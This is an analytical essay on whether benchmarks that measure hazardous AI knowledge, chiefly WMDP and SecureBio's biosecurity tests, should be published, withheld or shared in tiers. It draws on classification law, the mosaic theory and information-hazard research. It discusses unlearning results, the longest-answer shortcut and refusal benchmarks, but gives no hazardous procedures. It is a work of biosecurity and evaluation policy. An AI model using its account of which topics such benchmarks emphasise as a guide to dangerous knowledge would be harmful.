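An agency that invokes the mosaic theory doesn't have to show that a document is harmful by itself. It can say that an unnamed adversary might combine the document with others, and a person who has seen none of them can hardly argue. Pozen found that agencies relied on the theory more aggressively after September 11, 2001. He thinks their use of it is open to abuse and conflicts with the purpose of the Freedom of Information Act, and he argues that judges should examine such claims more closely than precedent requires. In 2008, the US Navy told its officials to consider classifying compilations more often. The Federation of American Scientists, which campaigned against excessive secrecy, warned that this practice invites misuse because it is even more subjective than ordinary classification.

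The government responds that its experts know things judges do not, and the judges in these cases largely accepted this. An intelligence officer may recognise the importance of a detail that looks trivial to others. Explaining exactly what an adversary could infer may also reveal it, and Executive Order 13526 lets officials leave the reason for classification off a document if stating it would disclose further secrets. Courts still require an agency to describe what it is withholding with reasonable specificity and show a logical connection to the exemption, according to Becker, and contrary evidence or a sign of bad faith undermines the agency's account.

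That answer justifies some deference, but it doesn't show that the claims are true. Becker's questions about summaries and the public catalogue suggest a better approach, because they were factual questions whose answers an outsider could have checked. A claim that a collection is dangerous usually depends on several facts like these, even when an expert has to make the final judgement.

### A benchmark under these rules

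Compiling an expert-written benchmark takes more than clerical work. Li and colleagues' specialists chose what to test and wrote the questions themselves. In Quist's terms, the benchmark has substantive value added, so even the most restrictive of these rules allows a reviewer to judge the whole benchmark separately from its questions.

Under Quist's rule, the reviewer decides whether the benchmark should stay private by identifying what the experts contributed and asking whether that contribution is dangerous, alone or in combination with the questions. In the pumpkin test, the main contribution is the judgement that splitting matters far more than soil. If every gardening book already warned about splitting, the benchmark would contain nothing new to protect. If only champions knew how much splitting matters, the growers might reasonably withhold the test even though each question was harmless.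 They could also publish ten questions on each subject, which would hide the emphasis but make the test worse.

The keystone principle suggests withholding only a few key questions. This works when two questions combine to reveal an answer, because removing either one solves the problem and the rest can go online. But it works badly when the selection of questions reveals the information. No single question shows that splitting is important, and the growers would still have given that away if they had removed any five of the ninety.

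The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's exceptions would apply more often to the description of a benchmark than to its contents. A download page might state that the questions cover every stage at which a beginner gets stuck, or that a government institute chose them. Either claim would make the same file more useful to someone who wanted to misuse it. A publisher could leave out both claims with little effect on researchers who only need to run the test, but researchers who want to judge its quality would need them.

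To meet the standard in Executive Order 13526, a publisher who wanted to withhold a set of questions would have to say what relationship the questions reveal together, confirm that no individual question reveals it, and describe the damage. Saying only that the questions "are sensitive in aggregate" would not be enough. Writing down the full explanation, even in a confidential memo, would partly answer Pozen, because another expert could then disagree with it.

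Becker's question about the public catalogue also applies here. A publisher could check how many of the questions and answers are already in textbooks, but finding nearly all of them there wouldn't settle the matter. Becker noted that entries might be arranged differently in the bulletins and the catalogue, and that a reader might learn something from the arrangement. The experts' selection is also an arrangement that a reader might learn from.

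### Where the comparison fails

Without classification rules, the government could keep almost anything secret. Private authors can withhold a benchmark without giving a reason, and the Freedom of Information Act doesn't apply to them. They can also publish it without asking anyone, subject to other laws such as export controls. Executive Order 13526 covers only information that the government owns, controls or has had produced. Most benchmark authors have no agency to send their work to, but someone working under a government contract or grant who thinks their work needs classifying must protect it and send it to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide. That work could include an evaluation, and AI developers have tested models for nuclear risks together with the US government.

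Nobody has formal authority to decide that a private benchmark is too dangerous to publish, so nobody has to follow the procedures that come with such authority. Under the US executive order on classification, an official who classifies a document must normally be identifiable from it, give a brief reason and set a date or event for declassifying it. The order also forbids classification to hide mistakes, avoid embarrassment or restrain competition. An AI company could give the same public explanation for withholding a test whether the test was hazardous, the company's model scored badly or a rival would benefit from publication.

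A government can also share a secret with thousands of people it has already vetted, and punish those who pass it on. When Quist wrote, the Energy Department's "L" clearance gave access to Confidential information about nuclear weapons, and its "Q" clearance also covered Secret information. A university group with a hazardous benchmark has no comparable list of vetted people, so to share the questions it must decide whom to trust and rely on contracts to bind them to secrecy.

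Officials who hold classified information can challenge its classification, and members of the public can ask for a review. Both can appeal to an interagency panel whose decisions only the president can overturn. This process can be very slow. The Information Security Oversight Office reported a backlog of more than 1,200 appeals in August 2026, with over half in the backlog because agencies had missed deadlines. But a researcher who believes a company is wrongly withholding a benchmark has no such panel to appeal to.

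Releasing information by mistake is harder to correct than withholding it by mistake. Under the order, an agency may reclassify information it has officially released only if, among other conditions, it can reasonably recover the information without drawing undue attention to it. Someone who regrets publishing a benchmark has little chance of recovering every copy, and publicly asking people to delete their copies would draw attention to the benchmark.

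Quist argued that withholding a clerk's compilation is futile because an adversary can make the same one. A Defense Department committee had called the practice an "attempt to do the impossible" in 1956. AI models strengthen Quist's argument because they now do much of the gathering and sorting that clerks used to do. But Quist also told reviewers to assume a highly qualified reader who knew all the related unclassified material. Few people fitted that description in 1991. A beginner with a capable AI model is much closer to it, so reviewers who follow Quist have more reason to be strict about individual items.

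US guidance has dealt mainly with officials' own use of AI. ISOO (2026) set out what they may enter into AI systems and banned them from putting classified information into any system connected to the internet. Those rules don't stop an outsider from giving a model thousands of unclassified documents and asking what they have in common.

How much this matters for benchmarks depends on whether models can also do the expert's part of the work. In the pumpkin library, that means picking out the 40 useful papers after fetching all 4,000.

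## The case for publishing questions after screening

Private researchers don't need permission to publish a benchmark, so those who publish one have to persuade others that they were right to. The fullest defence of such a decision concerns the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US non-profit, built this benchmark with the data company Scale AI and a group of academics and consultants, and released it in March 2024.

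### What private tests prevented

Li and colleagues criticize AI companies' evaluations of dangerous abilities as private, manual and highly specific. Each evaluation covers a few routes to harm, so a model that fails them all might still help with a route that nobody tested. Outside researchers also can't use a private test to find out whether a new safeguard works.

The intended safeguard was unlearning, which is meant to remove harmful knowledge from a model. Companies mostly train models to refuse harmful requests, but a model that refuses still has the knowledge, and determined users can sometimes get it out. Developers of an unlearning method need to measure what the model knows before and after, and two laboratories that each report success on their own private tests may have measured different things.

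A public test also lets people outside the companies compare models, a benefit that the AI Safety Newsletter's *Measuring and Reducing Hazardous Knowledge in LLMs* mentions alongside unlearning. These are good reasons to want a shared benchmark, but they don't show that publishing one is safe. The publishers relied on proxies and screening for safety.

### Testing for a secret without printing it

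A proxy question tests knowledge that tends to accompany the dangerous knowledge, without asking for the dangerous knowledge itself. Li and colleagues used three kinds, which they call precursors, neighbours and components.

Suppose a magicians' society wants to know whether a chatbot can explain the society's most secret trick, but can't print the trick in a test. It could ask about basic sleight of hand, which anyone performing the trick must learn first (a precursor). It could ask about other tricks that are nearly as secret (neighbours). Or it could ask separately about false-bottomed boxes, duplicate coins and distracting an audience, all of which the trick uses (components). A chatbot that knows nothing about any of these probably can't explain the trick.

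A model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker. But Li and colleagues acknowledge that a high score doesn't show a model could help one, since it may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps.

### How the questions were written and screened

The benchmark cost more than $200,000 to develop, or around $50 a question. Its questions cover biology, chemistry and computer security. Each has four possible answers, and at least two experts from different organisations checked its quality.

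The screening for sensitive information had three steps. First, experts flagged questions they considered sensitive, based on their own view of the risks, and the team immediately excluded them. Discussions with the specialists showed that most of the concern was about biology and chemistry, so the team added a second step in which two more experts judged whether each question in those subjects was sensitive. At two judgements per question, the biology and chemistry questions in the current version alone would account for 3,362 judgements.

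In the third step, outside lawyers helped assess the publication against two sets of US export-control rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which cover military items, and the Export Administration Regulations, which cover many dual-use ones. Both restrict technical information as well as goods, which matters because a file on a public website is available in every country. But both largely exempt information that is already public, so a collection of published facts is likely to pass, however skilfully someone chose them.

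The first version had 4,157 questions. Within days, according to the project's update notes, Li and colleagues corrected a fault that an outsider had spotted in how the computer-security answers were shuffled. In April 2024 they removed some computer-security questions for being too long and some biology questions for "insufficient dual-use potential", crediting people at Google DeepMind and OpenAI for the second change. That left 3,668 questions: 1,273 on biology, 408 on chemistry and 1,987 on computer security.

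The team kept 122 biology questions private because they contained sensitive information. It also restricted access to a collection of about 24,500 biology papers that researchers use for unlearning experiments, which includes the papers the questions were based on. To request the collection, people fill in CAIS and SecureBio's form, *Access to CAIS & SecureBio WMDP-Bio Unlearning Forget Corpora*, where they list their affiliations and collaborators and agree not to pass the papers on.

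The papers come from PubMed, a public index of biomedical research, so the restricted collection is much like the list of useful pumpkin papers. Copyright may partly explain the form. But if the choice of papers needs protecting, it is odd to leave the questions written from them unprotected, since a reader could use those questions to look for the papers.

### What the screening could not catch

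The flagging and cross-checks covered one question at a time. Li and colleagues made their main judgement about the whole collection earlier, when they chose the topics. They accepted that a public benchmark could not list every dual-use area of biology, and consulted outside biosecurity experts about which ones to include. They wanted areas that would show researchers what models should not disclose, but would not add significantly to the risk. For one late stage of the biological threat model, they deliberately included only historical material.

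This was a real check on the collection, and more than many publishers do. But the outside experts advised on topic areas and the later reviewers judged single questions, so neither group had to consider what forty questions on the same topic might reveal together.

This gap is more serious for component questions, which are chosen because each covers a piece of something dangerous. A reviewer who sees only one piece has little reason to object. The magicians' society could approve a question about false-bottomed boxes and another about duplicate coins, and find that it had explained most of the trick. On the other hand, if the 122 withheld questions included the key pieces, removing them may have reduced the danger far more than their number suggests. That depends on whether the experts who flagged them considered what the questions could reveal in combination.

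In a risk questionnaire at the end of their paper, Li and colleagues acknowledge that WMDP "may inadvertently serve as a roadmap for malicious use". They rely on screening to prevent this. But as with the pumpkin test, removing a few questions leaves the emphasis of the rest largely unchanged.

The benchmark's purpose adds to the problem. Unlearning should preserve useful knowledge, so the team chose mainly knowledge that helps attackers more than defenders. The April revision then removed biology questions that weren't dual-use enough. Both decisions improved the benchmark, but they also made the selection more informative, because a reader could be more confident that anything in the biology section was chosen for its potential to help an attacker.

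The selection may give away less than this suggests. The threat models follow stages that other researchers had already published. Many of the biology questions came from open-access papers, so the number of questions on a topic may partly reflect how much had been published about it. An attacker who assumed that experts considered the topics with the most questions the most important could be misled.

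### What the private questions showed

Li and colleagues used the 122 private questions to test their proxy. They compared the scores of Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, on the public and private biology questions, both before and after applying their unlearning method. On the public questions, Zephyr scored about 64% before unlearning and 31% afterwards, where guessing would give 25%. Its scores on the private questions were similar to its public scores both times.

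Li and colleagues concluded that WMDP is a reasonable proxy for especially hazardous knowledge. Their summary for general readers also reports this result, under the heading "Ensuring that WMDP is Safe". But the experiment is evidence only about whether WMDP is a reasonable proxy, which is a separate question from whether it is safe.

A proxy can predict an ability without helping anyone acquire it. Among primary-school children, shoe size predicts reading ability because older children have bigger feet and read better. A researcher could use a list of shoe sizes to estimate how well a class reads, and the list would be safe to publish because studying it wouldn't improve anyone's reading. An exam that shares half its questions with next week's exam also predicts next week's results, but publishing it would be a serious mistake because students could study the shared questions. Zephyr's scores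 don't show which kind of proxy the public questions are. An experiment could show this by giving one group of people the public questions on a harmless subject and testing whether they did better on the withheld ones.

The match is limited even as evidence that the proxy is informative. It comes from one model in two states. With only 122 private questions, a score of 64% has a margin of error of 8 to 9 percentage points, so "similar" is a fairly loose description.

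Unlearning also removed more than intended. With the first version of the method, Zephyr's score on ordinary virology questions from a general-knowledge test fell from 52% to 23%, while its score on college biology hardly changed. If unlearning erased virology in general, scores on the public and private questions would fall together whether or not the two sets were closely related. Scores on textbook virology questions might have predicted the private result nearly as well, with much less risk.

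Such questions would not have been enough for unlearning research, though. A researcher who wants to remove dangerous knowledge and keep ordinary virology needs test questions about both. The publishers therefore have a good reason to use questions close to the dangerous material, since they need to measure precisely what was removed, but this also makes the choice of questions more sensitive.

### What researchers have done with it

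The first benefit was a comparison of methods. Li and colleagues tested their own method, RMU, against three others on Zephyr. RMU trains the model to reduce the sum

L = L_forget + α · L_retain.

The first term pushes the model's internal signals towards a fixed random pattern when the model processes hazardous text. The second penalises changes to those signals when the model processes ordinary text, and α sets the weight of that penalty. The table gives the percentage of questions that Zephyr answered correctly after each treatment.

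| Treatment | WMDP biology (lower is better) | General knowledge (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.7 | 58.1 |
| LLMU | 59.5 | 44.7 |
| SCRUB | 43.8 | 51.2 |
| SSD | 50.2 | 40.7 |
| RMU | 31.2 | 57.1 |

The shared test in the first column makes it possible to rank the methods, and the second column keeps a method that ruined the model from looking like a success. Because the questions are public, rival researchers can rerun the comparison and dispute it. Later researchers have also used the questions to test other defences. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), for example, used them to test leaving dual-use text out of a model's training data.

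Anyone can now run the benchmark with a single command from a free library of tests from the UK government (Inspect Evals, *WMDP*). CAIS's *WMDP Benchmark* page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, has shown about 25,700 downloads. Many of these are probably routine test runs, since testing software often fetches such files automatically, but nobody can tell from the count who else downloaded them.

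Developers use WMDP mainly to compare their models with others. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives biology scores of 78% for a new coding model and 83% to 86% for three other open models, as evidence that the new model adds little risk. Developers can make this argument only with a test that everyone can run. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses the chemistry questions for the same purpose, but warns that higher accuracy does not by itself show an ability to make weapons.

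Developers may prefer a private benchmark for deciding whether to release a model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a safety policy that lists WMDP among its tests but ties deployment to an internal benchmark developed with SecureBio, on which the model must answer fewer than one in 20 of the restricted questions. WMDP, which is public, still helps to compare models, but this developer did not rely on it to decide whether the model was safe enough.

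### The longest answer

In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues reported that someone who knows no biology can score 46% on WMDP's biology questions by always choosing the longest answer. People who write multiple-choice questions often add qualifications to the correct answer to make it precisely true, and put less work into the wrong ones.

O'Brien and colleagues then gave three AI models only the four possible answers to each question. The models scored between 50% and 55%. All three were right on 405 of the 1,273 questions, or 32%; if they had guessed at random, all three would have been right on about 20. The models might have memorised the benchmark, but that can't easily explain the result of one model, whose training data reportedly ended in December 2023, before WMDP came out.

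A model that O'Brien and colleagues trained without any safeguards scored 53% on the full set, 73% on the 405 guessable questions and 43% on the other 868. Part of its apparent knowledge of dangerous biology was therefore skill at taking tests. An unlearning method could lower the score by damaging that skill while leaving the knowledge in place. Guessing could also produce similar scores on the public and private questions if the same specialists wrote both sets in the same style.

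The discovery also supports publishing. Outsiders found the fault because they had the questions. O'Brien and colleagues responded by using the 868 harder questions and a second version in which the model never sees the options side by side. A private test could have the same fault for years without anyone outside the company knowing.

Some of the other weaknesses were clear from the start. Li and colleagues warned that a fixed set of questions can't keep up with new threats, that models may have memorised the papers behind the biology questions, and that relying on WMDP alone could give a false sense of safety. Scores are also bunching near the top. GPT-4 answered 82% of the biology questions correctly in 2024, and the two best open models in the Code World Model report scored 86.4% and 86.3%, each with a margin of error of nearly two points. The larger problem is how far such scores are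 from an estimate of real-world risk, and Turner (2026) announced a review of it in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*.

As a benchmark becomes less useful to researchers, the case for having published it gets weaker. When every new model scores 95% on WMDP, attackers will still be able to see which topics it covers.

### How publishers argue now

More recent publishers make a similar case but discuss the collection more explicitly. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents on biological tasks, and major AI firms already use it before releasing models. In its impact statement, the publishers acknowledge attention hazards and say they left out one prompt, chose abilities that the public literature already documents, and focused on measuring what models can do rather than providing new uplift. They judge that the benefits outweigh the risks.

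Leaving out a prompt reduces what the benchmark draws attention to. The point about public literature is weaker, because a benchmark can still show which of the abilities described there matter most.

The same difficulty is greater for tests of whether models refuse the right requests. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) present 542 expert-curated prompts to help developers withhold the "tiny fraction" of biological information that could lead to catastrophe while leaving the rest available. They complain that some models give dangerous information freely while others refuse harmless questions. Developers need to know where experts draw the line between dangerous and harmless information, but an attacker could use the same knowledge to skip the harmless material.

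*BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), another refusal test, has 107 evaluations, but its public version contains only two paired examples. The full set is under restricted access, which its data statement describes as "consistent with accepted biosecurity research practice". WMDP's publishers, by contrast, withheld only the exceptions.

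## The case for keeping evaluation material private

Evaluators who withhold a benchmark can still release it later, but publication is irreversible. Some researchers would therefore make privacy the default, so that evaluators need a reason to publish a question.

In 2023, Shevlane and colleagues listed the main hazards of sharing evaluation material, most of which give evaluators a reason to hold something back. But they also recommended in the same paper that developers consider reporting results to regulators, scientists and one another.

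### What the material can give away

A test result can show that something is possible. Suppose most bakers have given up on making a flaky croissant without gluten. If one announces a success but keeps the recipe secret, the others still learn that the problem is worth more time and money. Shevlane and colleagues fear that a result showing a new offensive technology could attract investment in the same way. They repeat a remark that the most valuable thing to know about the nuclear bomb in the 1940s was that it would work. In his typology of information hazards, Bostrom calls this an "idea hazard", as opposed to a "data hazard", which comes from specific details such as a blueprint. The worry is greatest for the first result of its kind, because a tenth model with the same score as the previous nine reveals little new.

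Questions and answers are closer to data hazards, and other people can fine-tune a model on them. Elicitation techniques may work on similar models, so Shevlane and colleagues urge particular caution if a technique took creativity, expert knowledge or long experiments to find. This resembles Quist's rule for compilations, which protects what an expert added but not the routine part.

Evaluators also sometimes deliberately train a model to be dangerous, to find out how dangerous it could become, and must then keep that model secure. Shevlane and colleagues compare the more inventive work of this kind to "gain-of-function" research, in which virologists give a virus new abilities.

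Two further hazards justify more limited secrecy. If a developer shares strong scores before a release, rivals may rush out their own models and spend less time on safety. Shevlane and colleagues suggest that developers could tell each other when a model passes a high threshold and save the details for release day. The second hazard is that test questions can get into training data, and models can then learn to pass the test without becoming safer. This is a reason to keep some tests private, but it applies equally to tests whose questions are harmless.

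### Why a small chance of harm might be enough

Suppose publishing a benchmark brings a benefit *b*, and has a probability *p* of causing a disaster that costs *L*. Publishing is worthwhile on average only if

*b* > *p* · *L*.

If the disaster is 10,000 times as bad as the benefit is good, and the release has a 0.1% chance of causing it, the expected loss is ten times the benefit. A publisher who is 99.9% sure that the release is harmless should therefore withhold it.

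However, a large enough *L* would rule out almost any publication, including most safety research. The calculation also leaves out disasters that publication prevents. If a public benchmark leads to safeguards that lower the chance of the same disaster by 0.2 percentage points, the expected gain is twice the expected loss. Both changes in probability are too small to measure, so people have to argue about which is likely to be larger.

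*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett et al., 2018) recommends comparing how much new information would help good actors with how much it would help bad ones. It also recommends disclosing the information in whatever way puts bad actors at the greatest disadvantage, and anticipating hazards before the work begins. For a benchmark, anticipating hazards means settling the release policy before anyone chooses the topics, because deleting questions afterwards doesn't change which topics the benchmark emphasizes.

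There are several reasons to think bad actors might gain more from publication. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish point out in *Bioinfohazards* that biosecurity researchers probably outnumber people interested in bioterrorism and are often better educated or more creative, so they are likely to have many more ideas. If 100 members of a chess club each have a 2% chance of finding the flaw in a champion's favourite opening, there is an 87% chance that at least one of them finds it. If the club newsletter then prints it, a rival who had a 2% chance of finding it alone can read it there. Evaluators are in much the same position as the club, because looking for the worst case is part of their job.

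Defenders may also gain less from publication in biology than in computing. In *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions*, a guide for newcomers to the field, Bakerlee and Alexanian observe that programmers can usually patch a software flaw, while a biological weakness is often much harder to fix. Many of the best defences, such as cleaner indoor air, work against a wide range of threats, so people can build them without details of any particular one.

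Bakerlee and Alexanian also quote a 1999 email in which Ayman al-Zawahiri of al-Qaeda wrote that the group became aware of biological weapons only when "the enemy drew [al-Qaeda's] attention to them" by repeatedly expressing concern about them. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) reports that the group later drew on published research, but that its plan for an attack came to nothing. The warnings attracted al-Qaeda's interest but did not give it the ability to succeed.

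Bakerlee and Alexanian note that it could take a long time for someone else to reveal the same thing, although publishers often argue that it would happen soon. Darwin, for example, discovered natural selection about 20 years before Wallace. They illustrate the harm of early disclosure with an imaginary weapon design that accounts for 5% of the risk of biological catastrophe over 30 years and will become widely known in ten. Publishing it today would lengthen the world's exposure from 20 years to 30, which would raise that part of the risk by half. The total risk would therefore rise by 2.5%, not by 2.5 percentage points as Bakerlee and Alexanian state. If the chance of a catastrophe was 4%, it would become 4.1%, which is still a lot of harm for one document to do.

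Their guidance is fairly relaxed about AI evaluations. They considered the published red-teaming they knew of in March 2024 "fairly responsible", because it focused on whether models made known methods easier rather than on finding new ones, and because it could lead directly to safer models. They also include public methods for measuring what models can do among the topics that seem safe to discuss. So showing that an ordinary benchmark covers a dangerous subject isn't enough to establish that it is an information hazard.

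Atanda and colleagues at the research organisation RAND have developed a procedure for weighing risks. Researchers score a project from 1 to 5 for the likelihood of harm and from 1 to 5 for its severity, then use a grid to place it in one of four risk groups. For projects in the second-lowest group, they publish the results without hazardous methods or datasets. For an evaluation, that would mean publishing the scores and keeping the questions private. Because researchers assess the project as a whole and consider whether it might amplify existing hazards, the procedure could catch a dangerous collection of individually harmless facts. But Atanda and colleagues acknowledge that the grid is least reliable for very unlikely disasters. It can treat probabilities of 0.01% and 1% alike, although the expected loss is 100 times greater at 1%.

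### The unilateralist's curse

A group of careful publishers can still be reckless as a group. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that this happens even when everyone cares only about the common good. Suppose ten teams hold the same hazardous set of questions, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so the chance that at least one publishes is

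1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

Suppose ten teams hold the same evaluation material, and each independently has a 10% chance of publishing it. Once one team has published, the other nine achieve nothing by holding back, so the team most optimistic about publishing in effect decides for everyone. The chance that at least one team publishes is 65% with ten teams and 93% with 25.

Crawford and colleagues give a real example of people acting alone. In 1997, a rabbit disease began to spread in New Zealand after the government had refused an application to use it for pest control. The authorities believe that farmers smuggled it in and released it. The farmers may have been thinking of their own crops rather than the common good, but a few people who disagreed with the government's refusal were still able to override it.

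As a remedy, Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which would discourage people from acting alone. If the ten teams published only when at least six thought it safe, the chance of a mistaken release would fall from 65% to about 0.015%. If at least two had to agree, the chance would be 26%.

These figures assume that the teams make their mistakes independently. Teams that read the same papers and consult the same experts will tend to make the same mistakes. If all ten always reached the same verdict, the chance of a mistaken release would be 10% whether they voted or not. Giving every team a veto would also block many questions that are worth publishing. If each team independently has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking such questions dangerous, at least one team will block publication about 65% of the time.

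The calculation also assumes that every team holds the same questions. If teams write their own questions, small harms can still add up across publishers. A team would have to know what the others had written to notice this, and private benchmarks make that harder. Crawford and colleagues raise a similar concern about secretive businesses that divide work among many people, none of whom can see the combined result.

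### When caution becomes silence

An easy way to avoid acting alone is to ask a senior colleague first, as Bakerlee and Alexanian recommend. *How can we improve Infohazard Governance in EA Biosecurity?* describes how this can go wrong among people working on biological catastrophes within effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. Junior researchers may defer to senior ones without learning their reasons, and concentrate on the few ideas that everyone considers safe to discuss. A shared mistake can then last a long time, because the people who know the evidence won't state it and nobody else can dispute it.

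Ordinary conversation can catch such mistakes early. Crawford and colleagues recall that in 1972 a graduate student told other students about an experiment her laboratory might try. Another scientist then warned her supervisor about a risk the laboratory had not fully considered.

Bakerlee and Alexanian reply "Agreed, it's awful" to the objection that their norms are "awful for epistemics", meaning for how a community forms its beliefs. They expect even the best balance between openness and secrecy to be frustrating. A commenter on the essay gives a more practical answer, that advocates can justify most policies by pointing to natural outbreaks or laboratory accidents. A government can see the point of stockpiling masks without hearing about a secret weapon. This answer is less helpful to evaluators, because a natural outbreak is not evidence of what an AI model can do.

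Evaluators can instead let outsiders judge the evidence in private. The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* describes a large study of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work. Independent experts in biosafety and national security review the results, and their review determines whether and when the results are published. This gives the researchers less control over an awkward finding, though readers still have to trust the panel.

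Another commenter, who runs a biosecurity grant programme, thinks hazards explain only part of why organisations publish so little. Writing things up takes time, and organisations worry about donors and public relations. Outsiders can mistake these reasons for caution about dangerous information.

### Four reasons for secrecy

Evaluators have at least four possible reasons for keeping material private, and each justifies something different.

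| Reason | What it justifies withholding | Who could still see it | When it stops applying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing misuse | Anything that would help an attacker, including the choice of topics | Vetted people who need it | When attackers could easily get the same help elsewhere |
| Keeping answers out of training data | All current questions and answers, however harmless | Anyone who won't post them or train on them | When evaluators retire the test |
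| Commercial interest | Whatever customers pay for | Customers | When nobody would pay for it |
| Avoiding embarrassment | Nothing | Everyone | It never applied |

An evaluator may have several of these reasons at once, but preventing misuse is the most respectable and, as with government secrecy, the hardest to question. If a company reports only that its secret tests found a dangerous ability, or found none, readers can't tell whether the withheld details are hazardous or the experiment was weak.

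Ho and Berg consider benchmarks the only evaluations in current use whose reported results readers can clearly interpret, because readers can usually look at example questions. The publisher of a private test could therefore make its scores much more informative by releasing a few harmless examples, as long as they were typical of the rest.

### What Gray Swan and SecureBio hold back

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* is a public website with results from 17 benchmarks that the company wrote. Gray Swan keeps the questions private "so they stay out of training data". That reason applies to the whole collection, which includes tests of whether models' safeguards against helping with chemical and biological weapons hold up. It also covers the tests of manipulative design and flattery, even though publishing the flattery questions would give a terrorist little help.

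Misuse would be a second reason to withhold the weapons questions, though Gray Swan doesn't cite it. If contamination were the only concern, the company could publish a benchmark's old questions after replacing it, but the risk of misuse might remain. Gray Swan also has a commercial interest in its material. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* advertises private red-teaming that comes with transcripts and raw data. A business that sells testing has little reason to give its best tests away, though this doesn't show that Gray Swan keeps its benchmarks private for money.

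SecureBio's reasons for keeping its tests private vary because the question sets range from general biology to practical problems with agents that could be made into weapons. The risk of misuse is therefore a much stronger argument for restricting some sets than others. Its Virology Capabilities Test covers laboratory troubleshooting and, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, excludes explicitly hazardous material. The Frontier Model Forum says the test is available to safety teams, regulators and academic researchers on AI and biology.

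The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test is more sensitive, because biosecurity experts selected its pathogens for their potential use as weapons. Even a list of its topics might be revealing. *SecureBio AI* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) lists the test among SecureBio's non-public benchmarks. It also reports that SecureBio licenses evaluations to several leading AI developers, so restricting access protects a source of income too.

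Marshall and colleagues, who wrote SecureBio's BioTIER refusal test, share their data on request with organisations that have a record of AI safety research. They also hold back some prompts to detect whether developers have trained on the rest. Most of the 52 models they tested answered every prompt on a particular high-risk theme. The researchers did not name the theme, "for safety", because naming it would have pointed every reader to the gap, including those who might misuse it. A developer with access to the prompts can still find the gap by testing its own model.

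The public can learn something from the scores alone. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) shows that one model went from answering 37% of harmless and borderline questions to answering 57% in a week. The developer's original release report could not have included this change.

In its published principles, SecureBio distinguishes between reasons for secrecy. The group withholds information hazards and protected intellectual property. To guard against contamination, it keeps some tasks entirely to itself and adds "canary strings", distinctive text that helps reveal whether questions have leaked. It does not let developers redact results to hide poor performance, and it promises to state whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions.

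These are SecureBio's own promises, and outsiders would find one of them hard to check. SecureBio decides whether something is an information hazard by consulting outside experts, checking whether it falls within the BioTIER prompts that models should refuse, or both. SecureBio wrote those prompts and controls who can see them, so someone who disagrees with a redaction may not be able to read the standard used to justify it.

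## The case for disclosure in tiers

SecureBio largely uses its own standard to decide what to withhold and from whom. Under a shared scheme, evaluators would know in advance which readers should get which parts of an evaluation, and outsiders could check whether the evaluators had followed the scheme. The Frontier Model Forum proposed such a scheme for biology in March 2025, after discussions with experts and among its member companies. Under its proposal, evaluators should share something more widely only when they are highly confident that this won't create an information hazard or an attention hazard.

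### The Forum's three tiers

| Who gets it | Usual contents | Contents that may move, depending on the result |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Research question, field of biology, outline of the method, who took part, limitations; full methods and results for public benchmarks | Which models the evaluators tested, example tasks, how they analysed the results, main findings |
| Trusted networks, such as government agencies, other developers and trusted researchers | Detailed methods | Full threat models, detailed interpretation of the results, elicitation methods in outline |
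| Only those responsible for dealing with the risk | Training data, private datasets | Weaknesses of particular models |

The public would get a fair amount. A report on a benchmark would include one example question, without any hazardous detail such as the name of a virus. A report on a study with volunteers would describe their expertise and how well they did. Many of the experts also wanted elicitation methods made public, but the Forum found too little agreement to recommend this. It suggests that evaluators publish only general facts about their methods, such as how many hours they spent or whether the model had tools.

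The scheme sorts material mainly by which part of the evaluation it belongs to, and this mixes up different reasons for secrecy. Private datasets go in the most restricted tier whether they are hazardous or merely proprietary, so a harmless set of questions about school biology would get the same protection as a dangerous one. The Forum allows that evaluators may sometimes share private datasets through trusted networks, but it doesn't say how to vet the members. In practice, the developer or evaluator holding the material would often decide.

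### When the result decides

Eight of the Forum's 18 categories can change tier. For example, evaluators normally name the models they tested, but the Forum advises them to withhold the name of a model with a weakness that could significantly increase biological risks. Yet it also advises naming a model that is already publicly available, because outside security experts can then help deal with the problem. An evaluator who finds a serious weakness in a popular open-weight model could therefore justify either naming the model or withholding its name.

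Some experts want evaluators to publish more when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability. They argue that a detailed account of the model's performance is unlikely to help anyone do what the model can't, and that a company that wants to release a model on the strength of such a claim should let outsiders check it. If the model does cross a danger threshold, the Forum says that researchers may choose to publish little beyond the overall level of risk.

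There is a strong case for letting outsiders check the claim, but the argument that publication is safe because the model poses little risk applies only to the model's answers. The questions reveal just as much when the model gets them wrong. If a chatbot scores 20% on the pumpkin test, a beginner won't learn much from its transcripts, but the ninety questions on splitting still show what champion growers worry about. The next chatbot may also pass the same test. By then the growers will have published the details because the earlier chatbot failed, and they can't withdraw them.

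### The bird flu papers

Evaluators who use tiers need a way to deliver the restricted parts to the right people. The lack of one helped defeat an attempt at partial publication in 2012. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin reported altered H5N1 bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people. That December, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that *Science* and *Nature* print the conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the experiments. The government said it would arrange for people with a legitimate need to get those details. The editor of *Science* replied that the journal's decision would depend heavily on seeing a written plan for this.

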